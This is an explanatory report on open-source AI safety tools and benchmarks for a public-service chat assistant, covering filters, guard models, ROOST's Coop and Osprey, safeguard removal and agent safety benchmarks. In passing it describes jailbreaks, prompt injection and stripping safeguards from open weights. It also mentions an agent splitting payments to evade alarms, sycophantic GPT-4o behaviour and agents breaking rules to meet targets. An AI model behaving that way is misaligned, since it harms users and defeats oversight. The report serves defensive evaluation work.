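# Open-source AI safety tools: fragmented benchmarks, deployment costs and missing pieces

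## What open safety tools are and who needs them

Open-source AI safety tools are freely available datasets, benchmarks, test programs, filters and monitoring systems used to find, measure, prevent or watch for harm from an AI system. Such harm includes criminal or abusive content, discriminatory answers, leaks of personal data, and answers a user gets by persuading the system to ignore its instructions. Companies that sell access to AI models usually build some of these protections into the service. Developers who download a model and run it themselves have to assemble their own, so they depend most on open tools.

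### Open weights and open-source AI

A language model consists of an architecture, the code that runs it, and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are learned during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer has not published the training data or code.

Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves it for AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires developers to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

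Many well-known models don't meet this definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the results of volunteers' tests on a number of models, most of them now several generations old. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Others find the definition too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that the law often forbids resharing medical and other private data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

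For someone who wants to deploy a chat assistant, this dispute matters less than the difference between either position and open weights alone. With the weights, a deployer can test the model, retrain it and add filters. Tracing a bias to its origin is much harder because open-weight releases leave out the training code and disclose little or nothing about the data, as the Open Source Initiative points out in a comparison of open-source AI and open weights. Neither label certifies safety, and the open-source definition contains no safety requirements.

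### One request through an assistant

In an invented example, a small public-service body runs a chat assistant for residents on an open-weight model. The assistant works in English and Portuguese and receives one million requests a month. A resident writes in Portuguese that she has lost her job, gives her tax number, and asks what help she can get with her rent.

An input filter first checks her message against the body's rules on what the assistant may handle. The filter might mask the tax number, and it would try to stop a jailbreak, a message written to make the model ignore its safety training. The model then drafts an answer. Because a harmless question can still produce a harmful answer, an output filter checks the draft before the resident sees it and replaces it with a standard refusal if it breaks the rules. The system logs the request, the answer and both filters' decisions. Finally,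 staff review the conversations that a filter flagged or a resident complained about, along with a sample of the rest.

That last step covers very little of the traffic, so software has to do nearly all of the sorting. One per cent of a million monthly requests is 10,000 conversations, which at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, roughly a month's work for two full-time employees.

### The safety of a model and the safety of a system

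The model is one component in this chain. Under the EU's AI Act, too, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction and classes safety measures as an attribute of the system. Its example is a chatbot whose developers add content moderation and usage logs to an open model.

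Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for this view in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing e-mail, which may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never saw. To ensure that a model never helps with phishing, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write e-mails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in e-mail scanners for instance. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual abuse material involving children, and they make weaker claims about bias, accidents and hostile inputs.

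A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants that the essay makes important points but rejects its blanket rule. It argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes skill. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse, and attacking them in tests, remains useful.

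The public-service body should start from a model that refuses plainly criminal requests, then add safeguards based on what no model developer could have known. Its assistant exists to answer questions about local services, so writing a payment demand in the tax office's name is outside its purpose, however politely someone asks. Its answers about rent support also have to match this year's rules. A safety score for the model alone doesn't measure whether the assistant meets these requirements.

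### Five places where tools act

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sorts safety tools by the stage at which a developer uses them: data, tuning, filtering, evaluation or monitoring. The paper is the proceedings of an expert meeting, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety.

Data tools supply or clean the examples that developers use for training and testing. People who label those examples need a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with definitions. Tuning tools train the model further, for example so that it refuses a request it used to answer.

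Filtering tools work on live traffic. Many are guard models, which are separate models that classify an AI system's inputs or outputs against a safety policy. Three figures describe how well a filter works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the filter flags 180, of which 90 are harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 50%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 90 out of 9,900, or about 0.9%. Over-refusal occurs when a filter or model turns away too many harmless requests, and the service fails a resident if it refuses their question about rent.

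Evaluation tools measure a system's behaviour before and after launch. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A harness is the software that sends the test items to the model, collects and scores the responses, and records the run. Often a judge, which may be another model, decides whether a response is harmful or correct. When the tests are attacks, the result is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the harmful result, though benchmarks differ in what they count. A static evaluation uses items fixed in advance, so it is open to contamination, which occurs when test items or answers are in a model's training data. A dynamic evaluation renews its items, generates them, or adapts them to the system's responses. An ensemble evaluation combines the verdicts of several judges or the results of several tests.

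Monitoring tools follow the system in use, through its logs, complaints and repeated tests.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into five stages: training data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. It leaves out ordinary filters because anyone who holds the weights can switch them off. That makes sense for a developer who fears that a criminal will download the model. But the public-service body has no reason to switch off its own filter, so filtering remains one of the most useful safeguards for it.

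### What the deployer takes on and what it gains

François and colleagues note that most closed models that companies serve over the internet come by default with filters on inputs and outputs, or with software that rewrites risky prompts. A deployer who downloads a model's weights gets only the safety behavior the model learned in training.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two open-weight models, OpenAI warns that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other parties will build the systems around these models and decide how to keep them safe.

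So the public-service body has to choose its filters, check that they work in Portuguese as well as English, run them, and replace them when they become outdated. It also has to repeat its safety tests whenever it adapts the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) caused harmful behaviour in relatively safe models, even when the people doing it meant no harm.

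Nobody can repair the body's model remotely, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies stay in use. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If researchers discover a fault in the body's model, the body itself has to learn of it, test for it and install a replacement.

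The GPT-4o episode also shows an advantage of running one's own copy of a model. OpenAI's update caused the problem, and users of the hosted model had no control over it. A downloaded model stays the same until its deployer changes it, so a test result from March still applies in October, though any faults remain too. François and colleagues list protection from unexpected updates and control over every safety tool in the system among the benefits of an open ecosystem. This control extends to measurement, since some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy require the probability behind each decision. The closed services that François and colleagues name as examples did not disclose it.

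Openness can also improve privacy. Basdevant and colleagues list more private, local set-ups among the reasons to pursue it, along with less dependence on a single vendor. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Serving a million requests a month, an average of 23 a minute with higher peaks, may take more machines. If the body runs both the model and the filters on its own computers, the resident's tax number can stay there. But developers often combine open models with closed tools, and a body that sends every message to an outside moderation service gives up much of the privacy it gained.

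### The Columbia Convening

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 people took part, including staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, academics, members of non-profit groups, and officials from France, Taiwan and the United States. Twelve of them had spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. The proceedings, published in June 2025, contain a research agenda, a map of existing and missing tools across the five places, and a survey of content filters with a plan for developing them. The research agenda had already fed into the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025.

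François and colleagues describe three obstacles for developers who want to deploy open models safely.

- The field lacks standards. Tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, which lengthens development and raises its cost. Users of open models suffer most, since they have no built-in protections to fall back on.
- AI changes quickly, and safety tools struggle to keep up with new uses. The proceedings give the example of medical transcription software that put racial commentary and imaginary treatments into patients' records.
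- Regulation can oblige developers to control what goes into and comes out of their systems. The examples are the EU AI Act, the law on child sexual abuse material, and copyright.

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary published before the proceedings, also lists high deployment costs, a shortage of expertise and fragmented benchmarks.

These are the judgements of invited experts, partly taken from an earlier list by the AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions. They do not come from a survey of developers, and the proceedings do not estimate the cost of any of the obstacles. In 2023 the organisers had coordinated an open letter calling openness an antidote for AI safety, which is a reason for some caution about the proceedings' claims for the benefits of open models. The complaints about open tools are more credible because they come from people who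 build and promote such tools.

The Convening also chose a scope that suits the public-service body. It focused on unintended harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left out highly skilled attackers and the original training of models.

Its tool map lists tools that existed before the proceedings went to press, and the participants last updated the text in April 2025. François and colleagues added that Columbia and Mozilla had since launched ROOST, a community project to build and maintain open safety infrastructure. Some gaps on the map may have closed since then, but others remain. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still found only limited research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models, especially on safeguards that survive deliberate tampering.

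## Matching risks to tools and finding what is missing

The Columbia Convening's tool map consists of tables, one for each kind of risk, with a column for each of the five places where tools act. A deployer can plan its own protection in the same layout. In each cell, it can write which tool covers that risk at that place, whether the tool works in its users' languages, and who will run it. For an empty cell, it can note whether it chose to do without a tool or could not find one.

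### A grid of risks and stages

François and colleagues took their rows from existing harm taxonomies. They kept child safety apart from other harmful content because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, which makes testing unusually difficult. Their other rows are bias, privacy and simple attacks on the model, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in a message or document as an instruction. They have a separate chapter on agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as booking or paying.

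The grid below gives agents their own row and shows one or two of the convening's examples in each cell. A dash means François and colleagues listed no tool.

| Risk | Data | Tuning | Filtering | Evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Chat data for spotting predators (PAN12) | – | Matching against known images (PhotoDNA, PDQ) | General benchmark with a child-safety category (MLCommons) | Watermarks in generated images (Stable Signature) |
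| Harmful content | Labelled conversations (Aegis, BeaverTails) | Training that resists tampering (TAR) | Guard models (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma) | Attack and refusal tests (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests) | Watermarks in generated text (SynthID Text) |
| Bias | Sentences with stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | – | – | Comparisons between groups (Fairness Indicators) | – |
| Privacy | Business documents with confidential data (EnterprisePII) | Privacy-preserving training (Opacus) | Detection and masking of personal data (Presidio) | Leak tests (ProPILE) | Public lists of vulnerabilities |
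| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Collected attack prompts (JailbreakHub) | Training that disrupts harmful internal states (circuit breakers) | Attack detectors (Prompt Guard) | Records of attacks and defences (JailbreakBench) | Public lists of vulnerabilities |
| Agent actions | – | – | Built into some commercial agents | Simulated tasks and attacks (AgentHarm, AgentDojo) | – |

Bias has the most empty cells of the five risks in the convening's table. It is also the only risk for which François and colleagues did not comment on what is missing.

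A cell that lists a tool can also be misleading, because the tool may not detect the harm in question. The only monitoring tool listed for harmful content is SynthID Text, which marks AI-generated text so that software can recognise it later. The mark may help someone trace a text found elsewhere, but it can't show that an assistant gave a resident dangerous advice. François and colleagues also note that SynthID Text is not intended for production use.

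The public-service body needs one more row, for wrong answers. If its assistant quotes last year's income limit, a resident may fail to claim rent support she is entitled to. François and colleagues left such failures, including faulty translations at a border, for later research. They may well be the most common harm from an assistant that answers questions about benefits.

### The harmful-content row for the assistant

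For data, the body could begin with Aegis, which contains 11,000 hand-labelled exchanges, or BeaverTails, which has 60,000 helpful and harmful examples. Combining datasets is expensive because they use different harm categories, so somebody has to relabel the examples. Neither set is about local public services, so the body would need to write some test messages in both languages.

The body can leave the tuning cell empty. Further training could weaken the model's existing refusals. TAR, the method in the convening's table, makes it harder for others to remove a released model's safeguards, but the body isn't releasing a model.

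Filtering is the first task for which language rules out some tools. ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models, works only in English. Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages, including Portuguese, and 13 harm categories. Two of these categories, elections and specialised advice, need care in a public service because residents will ask how to register to vote and what the benefit rules mean. The body should test the filter on such questions before switching those categories on. It also wants to turn away requests unrelated to local services, which no general harm category covers.

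François and colleagues suggest running a small, fast filter on live traffic and a larger, slower one on the logs, where a delay does no harm. Their example pairs the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard with the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. For this assistant, ShieldGemma would miss everything written in Portuguese.

For evaluation, WalledEval packages 35 safety benchmarks, including some for multilingual safety and over-refusal. François and colleagues found many such benchmarks but said that model users have trouble running them and that most ask the model a single question. Single-question tests don't cover the follow-up questions that residents tend to ask.

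François and colleagues found few tools for monitoring a model in production, and recommended retesting it regularly with examples of newly discovered problems. The body could do this by adding the worst conversations from each month's review to its test set. Staff would still need software for the review itself, and some has appeared since the convening.

### Osprey, Coop and the Roblox models

Much of it comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that Columbia and Mozilla helped to launch. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* names those four companies as ROOST's founders, and they provide funding and technical expertise. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* presents two programs, both now at version 1.0, and a library of detection models.

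Osprey is a rules engine, a program that checks each event on a service against conditions staff have written and acts when an event meets one. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it to stop large-scale abuse as it happens. The public-service body might write a rule that slows down any account whose messages trigger the jailbreak filter ten times in an hour.

Coop is a console where human reviewers see queues of flagged items and decide what to do with them. It also provides automatic enforcement rules, statistics and a way to handle appeals. It began as Cove, a commercial moderation service. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), the organisation bought Cove's technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that others could run it on their own servers. The first public version followed in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

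ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes how Kyodo, a small messaging platform, replaced its home-made review system with Coop. Six reviewers use the console, the servers cost $260 a month, and the team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week. That is more than twice the workload the public-service body would have if it reviewed one per cent of its requests. In under two weeks, Kyodo also filed 19 reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual exploitation.

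The case study comes from Coop's maker, quotes a happy customer, and doesn't count the cases that Kyodo missed or flagged wrongly. It is still reasonable evidence that a small team can run the software, and it shows some of the work involved. Kyodo's installation has a server, a background worker and four data stores, and the team needed help from ROOST's community because the documentation was incomplete at the time.

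The games platform Roblox plans to add three models to ROOST's library. The figures in PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* come from Roblox itself.

- The PII Classifier detects attempts to share personal information. Version 2.0 extends it from 17 languages to 189 and raises its F1 score from 63.41 to 90.52. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and 100 is perfect.
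- Sentinel looks for early signs that someone is endangering a child. Roblox credits its early detection with nearly 70% of the cases that the company found in the year to 7 August 2026. This is not Sentinel's recall, because nobody can count the cases that Roblox never found.
- The voice safety classifier covers 30 languages and eight kinds of violation. At a false-positive rate of 1% it has a recall of 61%, so it misses 39 violations in every 100.

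Only the PII Classifier looks useful to the public-service body, which wants to mask tax numbers. Roblox designed the latest version to understand conversations in which users evade moderation with misspellings and coded language. A resident, however, might type her tax number openly and in a format that Roblox may never have considered, so the body would have to test the classifier on such numbers.

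### Free access to a closed classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse and connected it to Coop. Older tools compare an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of material that investigators already know, so they cannot recognise new images, which AI generators now produce in large numbers. A classifier estimates how likely it is that an image shows abuse, even if the image is new.

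OpenAI charges nothing for the classifier, but organisations must apply for access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop supplies both, and ROOST calls it the only free tool that does. Without Coop, a small platform might have to build a reporting system before it could apply.

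Coop and the classifier give their users different rights. An organisation can copy, inspect and change Coop, and keep using it if ROOST closes. The classifier is free to use but isn't open. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI provides it to vetted organisations through its own interface, so OpenAI can change the model, tighten the conditions or end the offer. There may be a good reason to keep such a detector closed, since an abuser with a copy could test images against it until one passed.

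The difference also affects privacy. ROOST writes that Coop keeps all the data Kyodo uses for safety within Kyodo's systems. But the diagram in the same article shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's Moderation API, an outside service.

The public-service body has no use for the image classifier for now, because its assistant handles only text. The classifier would become useful if residents could upload photographs of letters or documents. The body would then also have to find out whether its country's law requires reports to go to NCMEC or somewhere else.

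### Which gaps have narrowed

Access to child-safety detection has improved, but there is still no open benchmark for it. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for testing a model on child safety, and all the filters they listed for images of abuse relied on known material. OpenAI's classifier addresses this reliance on known material for organisations that pass the company's vetting. In OpenAI's early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the company's existing system.

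OpenAI also published a model card, which ROOST describes as the first for any classifier of this kind. In the card, OpenAI gives results by age, race and sex, acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and calls for shared, independent benchmarking. ROOST has started a research project on how accurately such detectors find abuse images, but this would not provide the test of what AI models do that participants in the convening wanted.

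*Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes a British research centre's assessment of five government-funded prototypes as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. According to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol and her colleagues found that detection tools often perform worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. OpenAI's disclosure suggests that the problem persists.

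Safety tools now officially support more languages. Most of the filters in the convening's survey worked only in English. Roblox claims far wider coverage for its models, and Casper and colleagues list newer guard models from Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA. But a single F1 score for 189 languages can hide a poor result in any one of them. François and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective API, Google's older toxicity classifier, rated German text as more toxic than it should have. Developers call a language supported when they expect the tool to work in it, so the body needs a recall and a false-positive rate measured in Portuguese.

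Osprey and Coop are a clear advance for production monitoring, and their use by working platforms is better evidence than a research demonstration. Both deal with individual events and cases. As ROOST describes them, neither repeats a fixed set of tests to show whether an assistant's answers have become worse since March, so the body would still have to schedule those tests itself.

The shortage of ready-to-use tools has eased more in testing than in defence. At the convening, the complaint about research code was that most training methods for helping a model withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection were not ready to use. For testing, Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a scanner that adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports to garak, NVIDIA's open-source testing framework. The scanner comes with 179 community tests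 covering 35 families of vulnerability, and six more from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who find new attacks. Mozilla reserves nearly 500 newer tests, on techniques not yet made public, for a managed enterprise edition. A small organisation can use the scanner to find attacks that work on its model, but it won't find an equally convenient tool for training the model to resist them.

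Existing tools remain weakest for agents. François and colleagues explain that harmless steps can add up to harm. In their example, a banking agent is allowed to check balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each is an ordinary function, but together they let the agent send three payments of $9,999 in the middle of the night and avoid the alarm that a single transfer of $30,000 would set off. A filter that checks one action at a time would miss this, so François and colleagues call for classifiers that assess the whole sequence of actions.

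Mozilla's scanner can attack anything with a prompt interface, so it may find prompt injection in an agent. Neither it nor any of ROOST's programs is presented as a way to judge sequences of actions. The defences that François and colleagues found in use were mostly features of commercial products. OpenAI's Operator, for example, prompted the user to confirm consequential actions and required active supervision on sensitive websites, which made it less convenient to use. If the public-service body ever lets its assistant submit applications, it would do well to require the resident's approval before each one.

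### Deciding whether to accept a tool

A free, popular and easily installed tool can still give wrong results. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reviewed AI governance tools in *Risky Analysis* (2023), published by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. According to François and colleagues, the review found that many tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness and explainability. Being listed in an official catalogue is therefore weak evidence of a tool's quality.

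For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 AI audit practitioners and surveyed several hundred tools. They found plenty of tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but too few for discovering harms or acting on audit results. The body should expect to do some of that work without software, for example by asking residents' advice services which wrong answers they have seen.

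Validity should be the first criterion for accepting a tool, because the others hardly matter if the tool measures the wrong thing. The body should look for independent results on material like its own. Precision in particular depends on how rare harm is, a point OpenAI's model card also covers. Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a test set where half of the items are harmful, about 99% of what it flags will be harmful. If one in 1,000 of the body's million monthly requests is harmful, the same filter catches 900 harmful requests but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision falls to about 8%.

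The body can check the remaining criteria more quickly:

- The licence must permit the intended use. Some of the privacy datasets in the convening's tables are for academic use only, and Llama Guard comes under Meta's own licence.
- Somebody must be maintaining the tool. Recent releases and answered bug reports are good signs. Classifiers also need retraining as the traffic changes.
- The makers should report results separately for each language that the service uses.
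- For security, the body needs to know where the tool sends data, who can read it, and how many components its staff will have to patch. It should also ask whether someone could turn the tool to another purpose. Peersman and her colleagues warn that software for protecting children could later serve to analyse private communications.
- The documentation should cover installation and known weaknesses. A model card that admits poor results for some groups is more useful than one that reports only an average.

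Coop meets several of these criteria. More than 50 people have contributed to it, and on 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added it to a registry that governments and UN agencies use to find open technology. The Alliance reviewed it against a nine-indicator standard that includes open licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy and platform independence. This review could save a small public body some checking. None of the indicators that ROOST names covers detection accuracy, which depends on the classifiers that an organisation connects to Coop.

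### Safeguards that users can remove

All of these tools protect a service only if its operator chooses to use them. They can't stop other people from downloading the same open-weight model and removing its safeguards. The model's developer can't see this happen or recall the copies. In tests with their Safety Gap Toolkit, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

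Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can withstand unlimited effort to remove it. They are unsure whether even the practical aim, making removal laborious enough to deter people, is achievable. Developers often report that their defences survive long attacks, but outside testers have broken them with much less effort.

Altered copies can also reach honest users. Open-weight models often pass through several developers, sometimes in different countries, any of whom could introduce harmful behaviour by accident or on purpose. The public-service body should download its model from the original developer's account and record the exact version it installed.

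Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical challenges in five groups.

- Training data (three challenges). Developers can remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. This has reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some experiments, but does less against simple tendencies such as toxic language. The challenges are to learn which harms it works for, to extend it across languages, media and model sizes, and to discover when dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data.
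- Training methods (three). Researchers want to make models forget dangerous knowledge permanently, or replace it with false beliefs without damaging the rest. They also want models that decline to use harmful information which they find through search. A model that knows nothing about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if someone hands it a textbook.
- Tests of altered models (four). The field lacks rigorous benchmarks for these tests, agreement on the worst case to test for, and an efficient way to tell which attacks and defences matter. It also has no practical means of checking the thousands of models that people share online.
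- Staged release (three). A developer might keep part of a model on its own servers before releasing the whole. It would need to stop outsiders from reconstructing the missing part and to reduce the delay from sending data back and forth. The third question is whether secure hardware or encryption could make limited release practical.
- Tracing models (three). Watermarks in a model should survive ordinary modifications, but current ones often don't. Researchers also need affordable ways to work out which model descends from which, and to prove how a developer trained a model.

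Model developers have published little about any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model, gpt-oss. None mentioned staged release, tracing or training against tampering. Some developers may have used these techniques without writing about them, but a deployer comparing models cannot tell.

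## Choosing safety benchmarks that measure different things

Because model developers publish little about safety, the public-service body has to test the candidate models itself. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks that appeared between 2018 and 2026, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes 40 for agents. Benchmark results are hard to compare because different benchmarks often give the same name to scores that measure different things.

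### Six differences behind the same label

Suppose one candidate model scores 90 on one safety benchmark and another scores 85 on a different one. The body can't tell which model is safer until it checks six things about each benchmark.

- The harm taxonomy. In NESSiE, the safety score shows whether a model keeps forbidden information to itself. CASTLE's score is about answers that are safe for a particular student, and MedSafetyBench's is about medical safety.
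- The source of pressure. In AgentHarm, a user asks an agent to do something harmful. In AgentDojo, the harmful instruction is hidden in material that the agent reads while it works. ODCV-Bench has no attacker, only a performance target that the agent can reach by breaking a rule.
- The unit of scoring. InjecAgent checks for a single act, a call to the attacker's tool. AgentHarm grades how much of a harmful task the agent completed.
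- The judge. A fixed rule, a human-written rubric or another language model may decide what counts as harmful, and each makes its own mistakes.
- The aggregation. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, combines very different harms in one attack success rate. This hides differences in risk, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out.
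- Usefulness. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

A high refusal rate is a good result on SafetyPrompts, where the requests are harmful, but a bad one on OR-Bench, where they are harmless.

### What an attack success rate counts

The benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue define attack success rate in different ways. Some count every successful jailbreak, while others count repeated successes with one strategy only once, grade successes by severity, or report how far a defence lowers the rate.

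The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. Suppose an attack on the assistant succeeds in 8% of attempts. A benchmark that makes one attempt per harmful request will give an attack success rate of 8%. Another benchmark makes five attempts per request and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.92⁵, or about 66%, so this benchmark will give 34% for the same model and attack. With twenty attempts, the figure would be 81%.

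Real attempts are often not independent. If 8% of the requests get through every time and the rest never do, the success rate after five attempts is still 8%. Converting one rate into the other requires the results of the individual attempts.

The rate per attempt helps the body estimate how many harmful answers its ordinary traffic will produce. The rate over several attempts is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve, since trying again on a public chat page takes almost no effort.

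Benchmarks also differ in which responses they count when calculating a rate. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran InjecAgent on 22 models and calculated the attack success rate among valid responses only. The share of valid responses ranged from 38.7% to 100%. If a model gives 40 valid responses to 100 attacks and obeys the attacker in four of them, the rate is 10% of valid responses but 4% of all attacks. It is unclear how to classify the other 60 responses, so the paper also calculated lower and upper bounds by counting every invalid response first as safe and then as a successful attack.

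Some benchmarks count attacks that partly succeed. In WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Many went no further because the agents weren't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. WASP calls this "security by incompetence", and the same attacks could fully succeed against an agent with a better model.

### A catalogue of 195 benchmarks

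Solanke built AISafetyBenchExplorer as a spreadsheet with linked sheets. One sheet has a row for each benchmark, with its task type, release date, number of items, languages, licence, and the availability of its code and data. Another has a row for each metric, with a description, the formula and any departure from the usual definition. Other sheets cover the research papers, activity in the code repositories and suitable uses. Fixed vocabularies keep the entries consistent, and a standard extraction prompt calls for traceable information and explicit formulas. Solanke reports no error rate for the entries, so anyone who shortlists a benchmark from the catalogue should still read the benchmark's documentation.

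The sheet of metrics is the most useful part for a deployer. Besides the clashes between names, it shows the reverse problem, in which scores with different names come from nearly the same test. NESSiE's Safe, Helpful and joint scores all use the same pairs of cases and the same keyword matching, so listing them separately in a report can make them look like three independent tests. The joint score is still useful because a model earns it only by withholding forbidden information in one case and providing permitted information in the other, which rules out always refusing or always answering. Solanke argues from examples like this one and has not counted how many of the catalogue's metrics clash.

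According to the catalogue, which gives no counts here either, the best-known benchmarks concentrate on risks that researchers have long known how to test, while newer, more specialised ones cover several risks that matter in deployment. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of a known risk, and only two are designed to find failures that nobody had anticipated. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

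Language is a more immediate obstacle for the public-service body. Of Solanke's 195 benchmarks, 165 are only in English. Much of the rest is Chinese or multilingual, and most other languages barely appear.

Maintenance is also poor. The catalogue lists 137 GitHub repositories and 96 datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face as stale, though the article doesn't specify how long a project must go without changes to count as stale. A fixed list of questions can stay usable for years without an update, but scoring code is more likely to break because the software it depends on changes. Known errors also remain if nobody responds to bug reports.

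Solanke puts only seven benchmarks in the "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited work. AdvBench, a 2023 set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations, although its paper is still an unreviewed preprint.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li and colleagues searched the research literature between January and March 2026. They kept 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave and set apart five related datasets, evaluators and defences. They classified the 40 benchmarks using six questions about method.

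| Question | How the 40 benchmarks divide |
|---|---|
| Where does the pressure come from? | Content in the agent's environment 13, other agents 9, goals and incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| How realistic is the setting? | Sandbox 34, container with real tools 4, tools imitated by a language model 1, live systems 1 |
| What can the agent do? | Use a fixed set of tools 26, use open-ended tools 7, plan with memory 6, write text only 1 |
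| Who or what decides the score? | Rules 28, a language model 7, a mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| What gets a score? | Single actions 16, patterns of behaviour 11, outcomes 10, underlying dispositions 3 |
| Does the benchmark measure usefulness? | No 24, separately from safety 12, in a joint score 3, through over-refusal 1 |

Twelve of the 40 benchmarks use attack success rate or a close variant as their main metric. The others use harm scores, unsafe rates, misalignment rates and various measures of their own. Only two give more weight to more serious harm. In most of the rest, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account. None of the 40 mainly tests whether an agent behaves the same way when the same task is worded differently.

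To test whether these differences affect the choice of a model, Li and colleagues ran twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are random. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, so they found no evidence of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

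This result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the eleven models scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. The AgentHarm scores came from 50 tasks per model, so many of the differences between them are within the margin of error.

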